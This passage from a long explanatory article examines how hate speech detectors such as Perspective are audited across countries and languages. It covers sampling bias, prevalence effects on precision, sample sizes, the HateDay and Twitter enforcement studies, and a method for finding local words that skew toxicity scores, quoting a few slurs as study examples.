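A random sample of posts contains hate speech in its natural proportion, which is tiny. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, cites estimates for large platforms that range from 0.003% to 0.7% of posts. At a prevalence of 0.2%, annotators who read 20,000 random posts will find about 40 hateful ones. Random sampling also requires access to the whole stream of posts, and researchers' access to platform data has been shrinking.

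Most researchers have therefore looked for hate speech where they expected to find it. According to the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), researchers had raised the share of hateful or offensive posts in every existing dataset of such social media posts, usually by searching for keywords or for users likely to post hate. For part of its training data, *NaijaHate* used 89 hand-picked hate-related keywords, and 31% of the resulting sample was hateful. This is a reasonable way to save effort when collecting training data, but it distorts the scores when used for test data.

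Sampling posts by keyword usually overstates recall, because the keywords tend to be well-known slurs that detectors already recognise. Suppose a country has 100 hateful posts. Sixty contain a slur on the auditor's list, and the detector catches 54 of them. The other 40 use local terms that are missing from both the list and the detector's training data, and the detector catches 10 of those. Its true recall is 64%, but a sample built from the list includes only the first 60 posts, so the measured recall is 90%.

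The size of this error can differ between countries. If the list covers American slurs thoroughly and Kenyan ones poorly, the Kenyan sample will consist largely of hate speech in American vocabulary, and the scores may not show a real gap. Asking residents for local terms, as Lee and colleagues did for CREHate, reduces the problem but still misses hateful posts that contain none of the listed terms.

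Keyword sampling can push the false positive rate in the opposite direction, because the harmless posts it collects often contain profanity and are harder to classify than ordinary chat. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three datasets and found that the more a dataset relied on slurs and profanity, the smaller its abusive class was relative to its offensive one. On balance, though, the usual datasets overstate how well detectors perform. Tonneau and colleagues measured an average precision of 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on their random posts, although the academic datasets also differ in topics and definitions.

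Other methods find hateful posts without a word list. In certainty sampling, researchers train a classifier on a first batch of labels, have annotators label the posts it scores highest, and retrain it. In *NaijaHate*, this produced a sample that was 25% hateful and had more varied hate speech than the keyword sample. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) uses pooling, a method from search engine research in which annotators label the items that several different systems rank highest. Both methods rely on detectors to choose the posts, so the sample leaves out hateful posts that every detector used scores low. Auditors need those posts to measure how much hate speech detectors miss.

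A better compromise is to sample posts at known rates. Annotators could label every post in the top 1% of a detector's scores and one in 100 of the rest, with each post from the second group counted 100 times. The estimates are right on average, but they can swing widely because a single hateful post that the detector missed counts as 100.

Weighting only works if every post has some chance of selection. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* drew an extra sample to study the hate speech that people were most likely to see. A post's chance of entering it was proportional to the likes, replies and reposts the post had received within ten minutes. About two-thirds of the hateful posts in the paper's random language samples had received none by then. Such posts could not enter the extra sample, and weighting could not correct for their absence, so only the random samples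 could support statements about hateful posts in general.

An auditor who has to use a keyword sample can check how far it differs from unfiltered posts. In *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Lwowski, Rad and Rios (2022) used keyword filters to select about 14,000 posts for annotation from 5 million written in 15 American cities. They then trained a model on 35,000 unfiltered posts to predict a post's city, and tested it on the filtered ones. It was right up to 38% of the time, compared with 6% or 7% for guessing, so the filtered posts had kept much of their local character. The test can't show whether the filter kept each city's own insults.

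### How prevalence changes precision

Even with perfect samples, precision can differ between countries when the detector behaves identically in both. Let *p* be prevalence, *r* recall and *f* the false positive rate. Out of all posts, a share *p* is hateful, and the detector flags a fraction *r* of those, which makes *p·r*. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, is not hateful, and the detector flags a fraction *f* of those, which makes (1 − *p*)·*f*. Precision is the hateful part of everything flagged:

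precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

A hypothetical detector with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 2% is run on 20,000 posts from each of two countries. Hate speech makes up 1.7% of posts in one country and 0.2% in the other, the rates HateDay found for India and Kenya.

| | Prevalence 1.7% | Prevalence 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 340 | 40 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 238 | 28 |
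| Other posts | 19,660 | 19,960 |
| Other posts flagged by mistake | 393 | 399 |
| Precision | 238 / 631 = 38% | 28 / 427 = 7% |

The detector catches the same share of hate speech in both countries and wrongly flags almost the same number of posts. Its precision is nearly six times higher in the first country only because there is more hate speech there. On a keyword sample like the one in *NaijaHate*, where 31% of posts are hateful, the same detector would have a precision of 94% by the formula.

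To reach 38% precision in the second country without losing recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.23%, almost nine times lower. When prevalence differs between countries, a detector generally can't have both equal precision and equal false positive rates. This becomes a practical problem when a platform has to set thresholds.

The formula assumes that *r* and *f* are the same in both countries, and an audit has to test this assumption. The false positive rate can be higher where people swear more, even if the detector treats each type of post the same way in both countries. Reporting the rate separately for offensive and neutral posts would show whether this is happening.

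### Average precision and what to report beside it

Average precision doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it still depends on how common hateful posts are, because precision at every threshold falls when they are rarer. A detector with an average precision of 38% in one country and 7% in another may rank posts equally well in both.

A rough correction is to divide average precision by prevalence, the score that random ranking would get. The ratio is how many times better than chance the detector scores. The next table gives this ratio for the random samples in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, using the best trained classifier or scoring service in each country. That was Perspective everywhere except the United States, where an open BERT-based classifier did slightly better.

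| Country | Hateful posts in 30,000 | Prevalence | Average precision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 167 | 0.56% | 28% | 50 |
| Kenya | 59 | 0.20% | 10% | 51 |
| United States | 52 | 0.17% | 7% | 40 |
| Nigeria | 51 | 0.17% | 5% | 29 |

Average precision and the prevalence of hate speech were both almost three times as high in India as in Kenya, so the ratio of precision to prevalence was practically equal in the two countries. Nigeria still ranks last after this correction for prevalence, but its position is uncertain because it had only 51 hateful posts.

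The ratio is itself biased in favour of countries with little hate speech. Average precision can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 180 at India's prevalence or about 500 at Kenya's. In the worked example, precision divided by prevalence is 22 in the first country and 33 in the second, although the detector is the same. Equal ratios for India and Kenya therefore suggest that Perspective ranked the Indian posts slightly better.

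Another option is to calculate precision from the detector's recall and false positive rate in each country, using the same prevalence for both. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the detector in the example correctly gets the same precision, 15%, in both countries.

Prevalence also depends on the definition of hate speech. In HateDay, which counts attacks on political groups, India's prevalence was 1.7%. The 2026 audit applied Twitter's narrower policy to posts from the same day, and India's prevalence was about a third of that. An auditor should therefore publish each country's average precision together with its prevalence, the definition of hate speech used, and the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold in use. Readers can then work out how much of a gap in average precision comes from prevalence.

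### How many hateful posts are enough

The margin of error on recall depends on the number of hateful posts, however many thousands of other posts surround them. For a recall of *r* measured on *n* hateful posts, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

HateDay has 31 hateful posts from Kenya. If a detector catches 70% of them, the margin of error is about 16 points, so its true recall could plausibly be from 54% to 86%. India's prevalence of 1.7% implies 340 hateful posts, which gives a margin of about 5 points at the same recall. Elsewhere, Tonneau and colleagues give 430 for India, which would make the margin about 4 points. The false positive rate can be measured much more precisely because harmless posts are plentiful. With a rate of 2% on 20,000 posts, the margin is only 0.2 points.

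An auditor needs about 320 hateful posts to measure a recall of 70% to within 5 points. At Kenya's prevalence of hate speech, finding that many means reading about 160,000 random posts. With three annotators per post, that would take almost half a million labels for one country, close to a third of the 1.6 million in the whole 2026 audit.

The simple formula is unreliable when counts are very small or rates are near zero. In the random Indian sample of *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, none of the 19 violent hateful posts had been removed five months later. The simple formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though 19 posts are too few to show that Twitter never removes such content. The Wilson interval, which the audit used for its removal rates, runs from 0% to about 17%.

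Average precision has no such simple formula, so researchers usually estimate its margin by bootstrapping. They draw new samples at random from the labelled posts, allowing repeats, recalculate the score each time, and see how much it varies. Tonneau and colleagues report 9.1% ± 6.1 for Perspective in Kenya and 8.6% ± 6.5 in Nigeria, a difference too small to rank the two countries. With 31 hateful posts, each contributes up to 3.2 points to the average, so Kenya's score could fall by a third if one of them dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

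Before collecting anything, an auditor can calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that a test would detect in 80% of repeated samples. For the difference in recall between two countries with *n₁* and *n₂* hateful posts, it is roughly

2.8 × √(r(1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

With 31 hateful posts from one country, 340 from the other and a recall of about 70%, the smallest gap in recall that the test can reliably detect is 24 points. The share of hate speech that the detector misses could be 20 points higher in Kenya than in India, and the test might not detect the difference. With 340 hateful posts from each country, the smallest reliably detectable gap would be about 10 points.

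Published audits have the same limit. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* tested whether Twitter was equally likely to remove hateful posts in different countries. It could have detected only differences of at least 16 to 18 points, so its lack of a significant result does not show that enforcement was equal. Lwowski and colleagues, with 900 to 1,000 posts per city, put their minimum detectable effect at about 5 points for accuracy, which is calculated from all posts. For recall, the formula above gives a minimum of about 11 points between Miami and El Paso, because recall is calculated from only the offensive posts, 216 in Miami and 404 in El Paso.

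These calculations account only for random sampling error. They assume that the labels and locations are correct, and a larger sample won't fix errors in either.

### Judging a published gap

A reader can test a reported gap between two countries with a few questions.

1. Did the researchers locate posts in the same way in both countries, and what share of users did the method cover?
2. Did they sample at random, or at known rates with weights? If they used keywords, who wrote the list for each country?
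3. Did annotators in both countries know the local context, and did they apply the same definition? If they used their own judgement, the gap may come from the judges.
4. Does the gap remain in the false positive and false negative rates, or when precision is recalculated at the same prevalence?
5. How many hateful posts does the smaller sample contain? With fewer than 100, a recall of 70% has a margin of at least 9 points.
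6. Is the gap larger than the minimum detectable effect, and how many pairs of countries did the researchers compare? Twelve populations make 66 pairs, and about three of those would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.
7. Has anyone found the gap on another day or platform? On the day that HateDay covers, the protests in Iran accounted for 16.6% of the use of Twitter's top hashtags, and a different news day could bring different targets and different errors.

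## The gaps found in a full day of Twitter posts

Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay so that a detector's score on it would resemble its score on a real feed. They started with the 375 million posts that Pfeffer and colleagues had collected over one day, 21 September 2022, and removed the reposts. They then drew 20,000 posts at random, without selecting by keyword, for each of twelve populations, giving 240,000 posts in total. Eight of the populations are language communities: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The other four are countries where people tweet mainly in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya.

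Each population had its own three annotators, 36 people in all, who used the same guidelines. They practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7, and then all three labelled the full 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or neutral. The majority decided the label, except that the annotators and an expert reviewed every post that had received a hateful vote. This review could correct mistaken votes, but it could not catch hateful posts that all three annotators had missed. In the country samples, the annotators were citizens of the country, except one of the three for the United States, a German who had lived there for more than five years.

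Hate speech made up less than 2% of every sample and 0.7% on average. Offensive posts were more common than hateful ones, by a factor ranging from 2.5 in French to 19 in Portuguese. The targets of hate speech also varied. In India, attacks on religious groups were the most common kind, and most of them targeted Muslims. Only the Indian sample contained attacks on people for their caste. The Kenyan sample contained no religious hate speech, and the Arabic sample contained none against political groups.

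### Scores on benchmarks and on random posts

HateDay tested Perspective, two small language models and up to five of the most downloaded public classifiers for each population. It also ran the detectors on two older kinds of test, academic datasets of labelled posts gathered for earlier studies and HateCheck's functional tests, which are short sentences that each check one ability. Across all detectors and populations, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay's tweets.

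Much of that fall was inevitable, because average precision depends on prevalence, and most HateCheck sentences are hateful while only about 7 in 1,000 HateDay posts are. The 9.4% score is still about 13 times what chance would give. It is the relevant figure for moderators, who have to read whatever the detector flags in a real feed, but it doesn't prove that the detectors were worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. It also averages in some weak detectors, and using only the best detector for each population raises it to about 20%.

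Benchmarks also rank the populations wrongly. The table shows Perspective's average precision, in percent, on each kind of test.

| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1 | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| German | 53.6 | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | no test | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 |
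| English | 52.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Turkish | 31.4 | no test | 6.5 |

Someone who had only the academic datasets would expect Perspective to work best in Indonesian and to be mediocre in French. On random posts, French came first and Indonesian fifth. (Tonneau and colleagues print two academic scores for English, 52.9% and 58.9%, but either one is far above 10.1%.)

With the best detector for each language, the five European languages averaged 23.1% and the three non-European ones 9.3%. French and Spanish account for most of that gap. Scores for English were lower than for Indonesian and about the same as for Arabic, although researchers have published far more labelled hate speech data in English than in any other language. The non-European average includes Turkish, which Perspective did not officially support.

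### The four countries

The next table gives average precision, in percent, on each country's posts.

| Country | Best detector | Best score | Perspective | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Perspective | 42.9 | 42.9 ± 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Nigeria | Classifier trained on Nigerian posts | 30.9 | 8.6 ± 6.5 | 2.6 |
| United States | Perspective | 12.3 | 12.3 ± 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Kenya | Perspective | 9.1 | 9.1 ± 6.1 | 1.5 |

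The gaps are hard to explain as a simple advantage for Western countries. Perspective is an American service, but it scored more than three times as high on Indian posts as on American ones, and the margins of error are too narrow for chance to explain the difference. Llama 3.1 also did best on Indian posts.

Some of India's lead comes from its higher prevalence of hate speech. Perspective did about 25 times better than chance in India and nearly 60 times better in Kenya. But low prevalence inflates that ratio, and HateDay has only 31 hateful posts from Kenya, so it can't show whether Perspective worked better in India or Kenya.

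Of the two counts given for hateful Indian posts, 340 and 430, the smaller is more likely. A count of 430 would mean a prevalence of 2.15%, but Tonneau and colleagues put prevalence below 2% in every sample, and Kenya's count does match its stated prevalence. They share the post IDs and labels with researchers who apply for access, who could count the posts to settle the matter. India has by far the most hateful posts of the four countries on either figure.

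In Nigeria, the classifier trained on local posts scored 30.9% and Perspective 8.6%. The comparison favours the local classifier, which was trained on the *NaijaHate* data that several of the same researchers had built under much the same annotation rules as HateDay, so the gap is weaker evidence for local training than it looks. The published margin of error for the local classifier's score, 1.3 points, also looks too small. Perspective's was 6.5 points on the same posts, and a sample with about 60 hateful posts can hardly support such a precise estimate.

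### What the detectors got wrong

No detector reached 50% on both precision and recall for any population. The highest F1 was 47%, for India.

Offensive posts accounted for much of the loss in precision. On average, 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring posts in each sample were offensive. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, American and Kenyan samples, offensive posts outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking. The share of offensive posts at the top tended to rise with the ratio of offensive to hateful posts in the whole sample.

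Some neutral posts also scored highly. Several quoted hate speech in order to discuss it, such as one that asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others contained words spelled like a slur, such as "noggers", which Portuguese-speaking gamers use to mean disappointing. Many of the rest were replies that named a group, such as "We know you are gay". Such a reply could be hateful or friendly, and annotators who can't see the post it answers have to guess, so some of the high scores that look like errors may be correct.

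Tonneau and colleagues also studied the hateful posts that detectors missed, counting a post as missed if its score from the best detector fell outside the top 1%. Attacks on political groups were overrepresented among the missed posts in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in 7. Religious and racial attacks were underrepresented among them in most samples, so the detectors found those more easily. Annotators had also disagreed more often about the missed posts.

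The 1% cut-off works badly for India. It selects only 200 of the 20,000 posts in the sample, but at least 340 are hateful, so even a perfect detector would miss at least 140 of them.

### Whether the choice of targets explains the scores

Since detectors often missed political attacks, Tonneau and colleagues asked whether researchers had been collecting the wrong kinds of hate speech. For each population, they compared the share of the academic datasets that dealt with each type of target (religion, race, sexual orientation, gender and politics) with the share of the hate speech in HateDay that did. They measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the two sources have no type of target in common.

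Average precision was higher for populations where the groups attacked in the labelled posts better matched those attacked on Twitter (correlation 0.76, p = 0.003). The number of labelled posts did not correlate significantly with the scores (−0.47, p = 0.127). The French academic datasets hold 18,071 labelled posts and the English ones 590,142, yet the best French score on HateDay was almost four times the English one. If this match explains the scores, a team that wants a better detector for a country should label posts about the groups that people there actually attack, and shouldn't expect much from adding more data of the usual kind.

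The correlation of 0.76 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only twelve populations and its 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.93. The populations are also not independent, because the English and American samples overlap and Tonneau and colleagues compared both with the same academic datasets.

It is also unclear how the match could have produced the scores. Tonneau and colleagues used the academic datasets as a stand-in for the detectors' training data. Perspective was the best detector for ten of the twelve populations, but Jigsaw trained it largely on its own collections of comments. The stand-in therefore makes good sense only for the German and Nigerian samples, where publicly available classifiers performed best.

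Prevalence could produce a similar pattern. HateDay's prevalence figures are incomplete, but *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by the same team, gives a full set for the same day. There, the correlation between prevalence and the best detector's average precision is 0.50 across all twelve populations. Without Turkish, it is 0.77, about the same as the correlation for target match. Prevalence could therefore explain much of the variation in the HateDay scores, but the two studies' labels differ, so these correlations don't show that it does.

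Target coverage probably still matters, as the pattern of missed political posts also suggests. A cleaner test would train one classifier with and without posts about a neglected target, then compare the two versions on the same random sample so that prevalence is identical for both.

### What a single day can settle

A random sample of a full day's posts is good evidence of how rare hate speech is and how detectors handle ordinary posts. The gap between 40% and 9.4% is too large to be explained by the choice of day, and detectors would presumably confuse swearing with hatred on other days too.

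Differences between countries are less reliable, because the amount of hate speech varies with the news. India's 1.7% could be typical, or it could reflect an unusually high rate on the day sampled. Sampling several days across a year would show how much the ranking of countries changes, but the original collection relied on free research access that Twitter's new owners have since withdrawn.

The sample also leaves out hate speech in images, audio and video, and covers only one platform. Pfeffer and colleagues collected each post about ten minutes after it appeared, so anything that Twitter blocked sooner is missing. Platforms have private detectors that can use a user's history and reports from other users, whereas HateDay tests only what outsiders can do with public tools and text.

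### The same day under Twitter's own rules

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, by the seven HateDay researchers and three colleagues, uses a larger sample of 540,000 posts from the same day, 21 September 2022. For each of the twelve populations, the researchers drew 30,000 posts at random and another 15,000 weighted by the reactions each post received in its first ten minutes. This time, annotators applied Twitter's Hateful Conduct Policy as it stood that day, which protected groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation, but not political groups.

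The study's first author then checked every post that had received a hateful vote. This kept the standard uniform, but it also meant that one person made the final decision on posts from Kenya, India and ten other populations. Annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. Detectors did worst in Turkish and well in Spanish, so noisy labels don't explain the gaps between languages.

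Under the narrower policy, the prevalence of hateful posts averaged 0.29% across the eight languages, or about 225,000 posts a day. The team estimated that someone who reads 200 posts a day in chronological order would see a hateful one roughly every two days and a violent one every three weeks.

The next table gives Perspective's results on the random samples. It was the best of the scoring detectors in all eight languages.

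| Language | Hateful posts in 30,000 | Average precision | Times better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 31% | 51 |
| Spanish | 97 | 28% | 87 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 21% | 197 |
| German | 74 | 12% | 49 |
| English | 58 | 11% | 57 |
| Arabic | 76 | 8% | 32 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 8% | 65 |
| Turkish | 151 | 2% | 4 |

Perspective failed most clearly on Turkish, where it did only four times better than chance even though Turkish had the second-highest prevalence of hate speech, which should raise average precision. It was also weak on Arabic. Its average precision on Indonesian was low, but relative to chance it did better there than on French, German and English, so most of the low score comes from Indonesian having little hate speech. The ratio to chance was very high for Portuguese, but it is based on 32 posts.

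The best detector's score fell for nine of the twelve populations between HateDay and this study. The new policy had removed political attacks, the posts that detectors missed most, from the hateful class. This should have raised scores if missed political posts had been the main problem. But hate speech also became rarer, and any political attack that a detector ranked highly now counted as a false positive, both of which pushed scores down.

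The Nigerian result changed most. The local classifier that had scored 30.9% was tested again, but the best score this time was Perspective's 5%, so the local classifier scored 5% at most. Such a large fall on posts from the same day suggests that the local classifier's earlier lead depended heavily on the labels it shared with HateDay.

The team also tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. They gave it a detailed definition of hate speech and told it to treat posts that were merely offensive or political as not hateful. GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision. The test is hard for any model because hate speech is so rare. At the English prevalence of 0.19%, a model that catches 90% of hateful posts must wrongly flag no more than about one in 570 harmless posts for half of its flags to be correct. An auditor would need to rerun the test on the stronger models OpenAI has released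 since.

Perspective and the trained classifiers were much better at ranking posts than at deciding which to remove. On average across the languages, half of the hateful posts fell within the top 3.2% of scores, but reviewing that share in English would mean reading about 1.6 million posts a day.

### What Twitter took down

In February 2023, five months after the posts appeared, the team checked which were still online. Of the 706 hateful posts in the random language samples, 144 (20.4%) were gone.

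Even 20.4% probably overstates how many of the hateful posts Twitter removed. Accounts that the company had suspended wrote 8.6% of them. Another 11.8% had been deleted individually, and Twitter's records don't show whether the company or the user deleted them. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4%.

Hateful posts were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other posts, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 5.6. The difference was about 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Violent hate speech disappeared no more often than the rest. One of the violent posts still online urged people to eradicate "the indigenous people, starting with you".

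The study's supplement gives the results for each country. The last column shows the share of hateful posts whose authors Twitter had suspended.

| Country | Hateful posts | Gone after five months | 95% interval | Author suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 167 | 32 (19%) | 14–26% | 12.0% |
| United States | 52 | 8 (15%) | 8–28% | 9.6% |
| Kenya | 59 | 6 (10%) | 5–20% | 5.1% |
| Nigeria | 51 | 4 (8%) | 3–18% | 2.0% |

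Enforcement looks weaker in Kenya and Nigeria, but their rates come from six and four posts, and the intervals for all four countries overlap. After the team adjusted for differences such as account age and number of followers, the effect of hate speech on removal did not differ significantly between countries (p = 0.09). Across the four countries, hateful posts were 5.5 percentage points more likely to disappear than others. Without India, the difference shrank to 1.3 points and was no longer significant. Twitter's private detectors may also have worked better in India, where detection scores were highest, but four countries are too few to test that.

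At the time, Germany's Network Enforcement Act required platforms to remove illegal content such as hate speech. Yet only 16% of hateful German posts had disappeared from Twitter, a share no higher than in the other languages. The researchers suggest this may be because German regulators had fined platforms for poor reporting and procedures, not for leaving posts up.

Twitter changed hands in late October 2022, partway through the five months, so some moderation decisions came from the new management. The team attributes most of the decisions to the old moderation staff, who stayed for about the first month. The results did not change when the team repeated the analysis without the 31 users whose suspensions the new owners had reversed. Removal rates were also low in earlier data. A study of English posts from 2020 found that Twitter had removed 3.6% of hateful ones within a month, and according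 to leaked documents, Facebook's rate was about 5% in 2021.

### How far the reported moderators would go

The last part of the study simulates a moderation team that uses a detector to decide what to read. The detector scores every post in a language. The simulation multiplies each score by the logarithm of one plus the post's early engagement and ranks the posts by the result, and moderators read from the top. Each moderator reads 100 posts an hour for eight hours, and each post needs three readers, so the team finishes about 267 posts a day per moderator. Reading 1% of the roughly 51 million English posts would take about 1,900 moderators.

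The team used the number of moderators per language that X reported to the European Union in 2023. It counted 31% of them as working on hate speech, matching the share of X's manual decisions in 2024 that concerned hate speech. It then calculated the share of engagement with hateful posts that these moderators would have prevented, assuming they acted soon after each post appeared.

The moderators X reported employing would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful posts across six languages. X gave no figures for Indonesian or Turkish. Engagement would have fallen meaningfully in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have been left almost unmoderated. Moderators would have seen about 25% of the hateful posts in German and 1% in Spanish.

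The detector explains only part of these differences. Perspective ranked Spanish and Portuguese posts better than German or English ones, both relative to chance and in absolute terms, so the problem in Spanish and Portuguese is mostly a shortage of moderators to review what it finds. Arabic has both weaker detection and too few moderators. About 1,000 moderators would protect German users well, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result.

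Preventing 80% of engagement with hate speech in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. English alone would cost 1.3%, and German about $21 million. With one reader per post and twice the reading speed, the cost for all eight languages would fall to 1.3%. Catching 80% of hateful posts, whether or not anyone had reacted to them, would cost 16.6% with the original number of readers and reading speed. This costs much more because 11% of hateful posts received 80% of the engagement.

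That distinction also explains why Tonneau and colleagues changed their conclusions about moderation. The first version of HateDay, in 2024, called human review of detector flags prohibitively costly, because moderators would have to read at least 10% of all posts to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. The 2025 conference version said instead that high moderation rates required substantial human oversight. The 2026 study calls large reductions in exposure financially feasible. Detectors had not become much better in the meantime, but the team had switched its main measure from posts to engagement.

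The simulation overstates how much engagement moderators could prevent. It ranks posts by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented, although moderators can't prevent likes that people have already given. It also assumes that moderators judge every post correctly. On the other hand, it makes the staffing look worse than it was, because X reported its numbers a year after the posts appeared and after large layoffs. Most of these assumptions apply equally to every language, so they should affect the totals more than the ranking of the languages.

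The simulation has no results by country. X reported its moderators by language, so the simulation counts an English-speaking reviewer the same for a post from Nairobi as for one from Ohio, whether or not the reviewer knows any Kenyan slurs.

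## Tracing errors to particular words and to the training data

Like a moderator, a detector can lack local knowledge. An auditor can sometimes trace its errors to harmless words that raise its hate speech score, often the names of regions, nationalities or religions, and to local slurs that it has never learned.

### Perspective's scores for Indian words in 2021

Ghosh and colleagues found both faults in Perspective in 2021 by testing it on pairs of sentences that differed in one word or phrase. Their paper, *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, gives four pairs from India.

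| Sentence | Score | Replacement | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "Californian" for "Tamilian" | 0.17 |
| "ya ALLAH have mercy on those muslims suffering out there" | 0.67 | "people" for "muslims" | 0.36 |
| "Looks at these presstitutes, again only one side of the story!" | 0.18 | "prostitutes in the press" for "presstitutes" | 0.71 |
| A Hindi insult, then "let it go!" | 0.10 | The English equivalent of the insult | 0.97 |

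Tamilians are the Tamil people of southern India, and "presstitute" is an insult for journalists. At the common threshold of 0.7, Perspective would have flagged the remark that someone is Tamil.

These scores measure toxicity, not hate speech. Neither the Hindi swear word nor "presstitute" attacks people for their religion, ethnicity or gender, so a hate speech detector should not flag either. Perspective's weak reaction to "porki", a slur for Pakistanis, was a more serious miss.

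The scores are also several years old, and Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a full record of the changes. *Bye Bye Perspective API*, by Hartmann and colleagues, cites a test in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic than an earlier version did on the same set. The four pairs are examples of such errors, but Perspective may score the same sentences differently today.

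### How to find the words

Ghosh and colleagues wanted a method that would find such words without anyone listing them in advance. They collected 73 million tweets written in 2018 and 2019 in India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. Many people in these countries tweet in English, but their English often differs from the text Perspective was probably trained on. They used Perspective to score the tweets, so the method needed no human labels at this stage.

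For each country, they looked for words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective had scored as toxic, compared with the other tweets from that country. A statistical correction kept very rare words from dominating the lists. Many of the remaining words were swear words that people use everywhere. To filter these out, they pooled equal numbers of toxic-scored tweets from all seven countries and kept a word only if it was significantly more frequent in one country's tweets than expected from the pool. The final lists ranged from 260 words for Jamaica to 666 for India.

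A word on such a list may be an insult that the detector rightly recognises or a harmless word that wrongly raises the score. It may also have no effect on the score but appear next to words that do, as a harmless place name or an unknown slur might. Word counts can't separate these cases, so Ghosh and colleagues tested each word on its own.

They wrote 33 template sentences about an unnamed person, with scores ranging from 0.05 for "The person is there" to 0.89 for "Person sucks". They then replaced "person" with each noun or name on the list (77% of its words), which gave each of these words a profile of 33 new scores. For India, this would take roughly 17,000 queries, few enough to repeat with most detectors that return a score.

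The k-means algorithm then grouped words with similar profiles. Ghosh and colleagues tried three to six groups and chose four after inspecting the results. The table shows the groups for India.

| Effect on the template sentences | Examples | What the words mostly are |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the scores, most of all for sentences in the middle of the range | muslim, hindu, pakistani, feminist | Harmless words that the detector treats as toxic |
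| Raised almost every sentence to a very high score | morons, scumbag, imbecile | Insults that the detector knows |
| Raised the scores of mild sentences but hardly changed hostile ones | terrorist, corrupt, presstitute, porki | Insults that the detector partly recognises |
| Changed almost nothing | journalist, wife, country, congi | Harmless words, and insults that the detector doesn't know |

"Congi" is an insult for supporters of India's Congress Party. The grouping uses each word's whole profile instead of its average effect, because a mild word that adds a little to every sentence could have the same average as an identity term that adds a lot to a few.

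The word "indian" shows why the templates are useful. Ghosh and colleagues gave it as an example of a harmless word that merely appears near toxic ones, but the grouping put it with "muslim" and "hindu", among the words that themselves raised the score.

The search is weaker at finding slurs that Perspective doesn't recognize. Because it starts from tweets that Perspective scored as toxic, it can find such a slur only if people often use it alongside words that Perspective does recognize. For slurs that mostly appear in otherwise mild sentences, an auditor would do better to collect slurs from residents and put them directly into the templates.

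Such faults don't always lower a country's average precision. Most of the religious hate speech in HateDay's Indian sample targeted Muslims. If Perspective still reacted to the word "muslim" in 2022, it would have scored prayers for Muslims too high but also ranked real attacks on Muslims higher. This may partly explain why Perspective did better on Indian posts than on American ones, although HateDay used Perspective's "identity attack" score and Ghosh and colleagues used its toxicity score.

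### Where Nigerian raters disagreed

To check whether the groups matched local opinion, Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 raters in each country except Jamaica, where they could not find any. Each rater labelled 60 words as inoffensive, sometimes offensive, highly offensive or unknown. Ten were control words, and the researchers excluded anyone who got more than three wrong. In each of the other countries, 250 words received five ratings each.

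If Perspective was wrong about words like "muslim" and "feminist", local raters should find them about as inoffensive as the words that did not change its scores. In India, ratings for these two groups of words did not differ significantly. The insults that Perspective partly recognised should be more offensive than both groups. In every country, raters found them more offensive than the words that did not change its scores and less offensive than the well-known insults.

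In Nigeria, by contrast, raters found the supposedly harmless words more offensive than the words that changed nothing, and slightly more offensive than the partly recognised insults. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that people in a country can interpret words differently from outsiders.

The way the words were grouped is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The Nigerian group of "harmless" words included "junkie" and "maggot" as well as "feminist" and "africans", and "maggot" is an insult in any country. The group of partly recognised insults included "nigerians", which would have lowered its average. The group averages therefore can't show whether Nigerians object to "feminist", and the ratings of individual words would be a better test.

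The raters may also not have been typical of their countries. Ghosh and colleagues warn that their Indian raters probably over-represented the middle class, upper castes and a few states with technology hubs. This matters most for words about caste, because people who rated a caste slur as mild may never have been its target.

### How harmless words become signals of abuse

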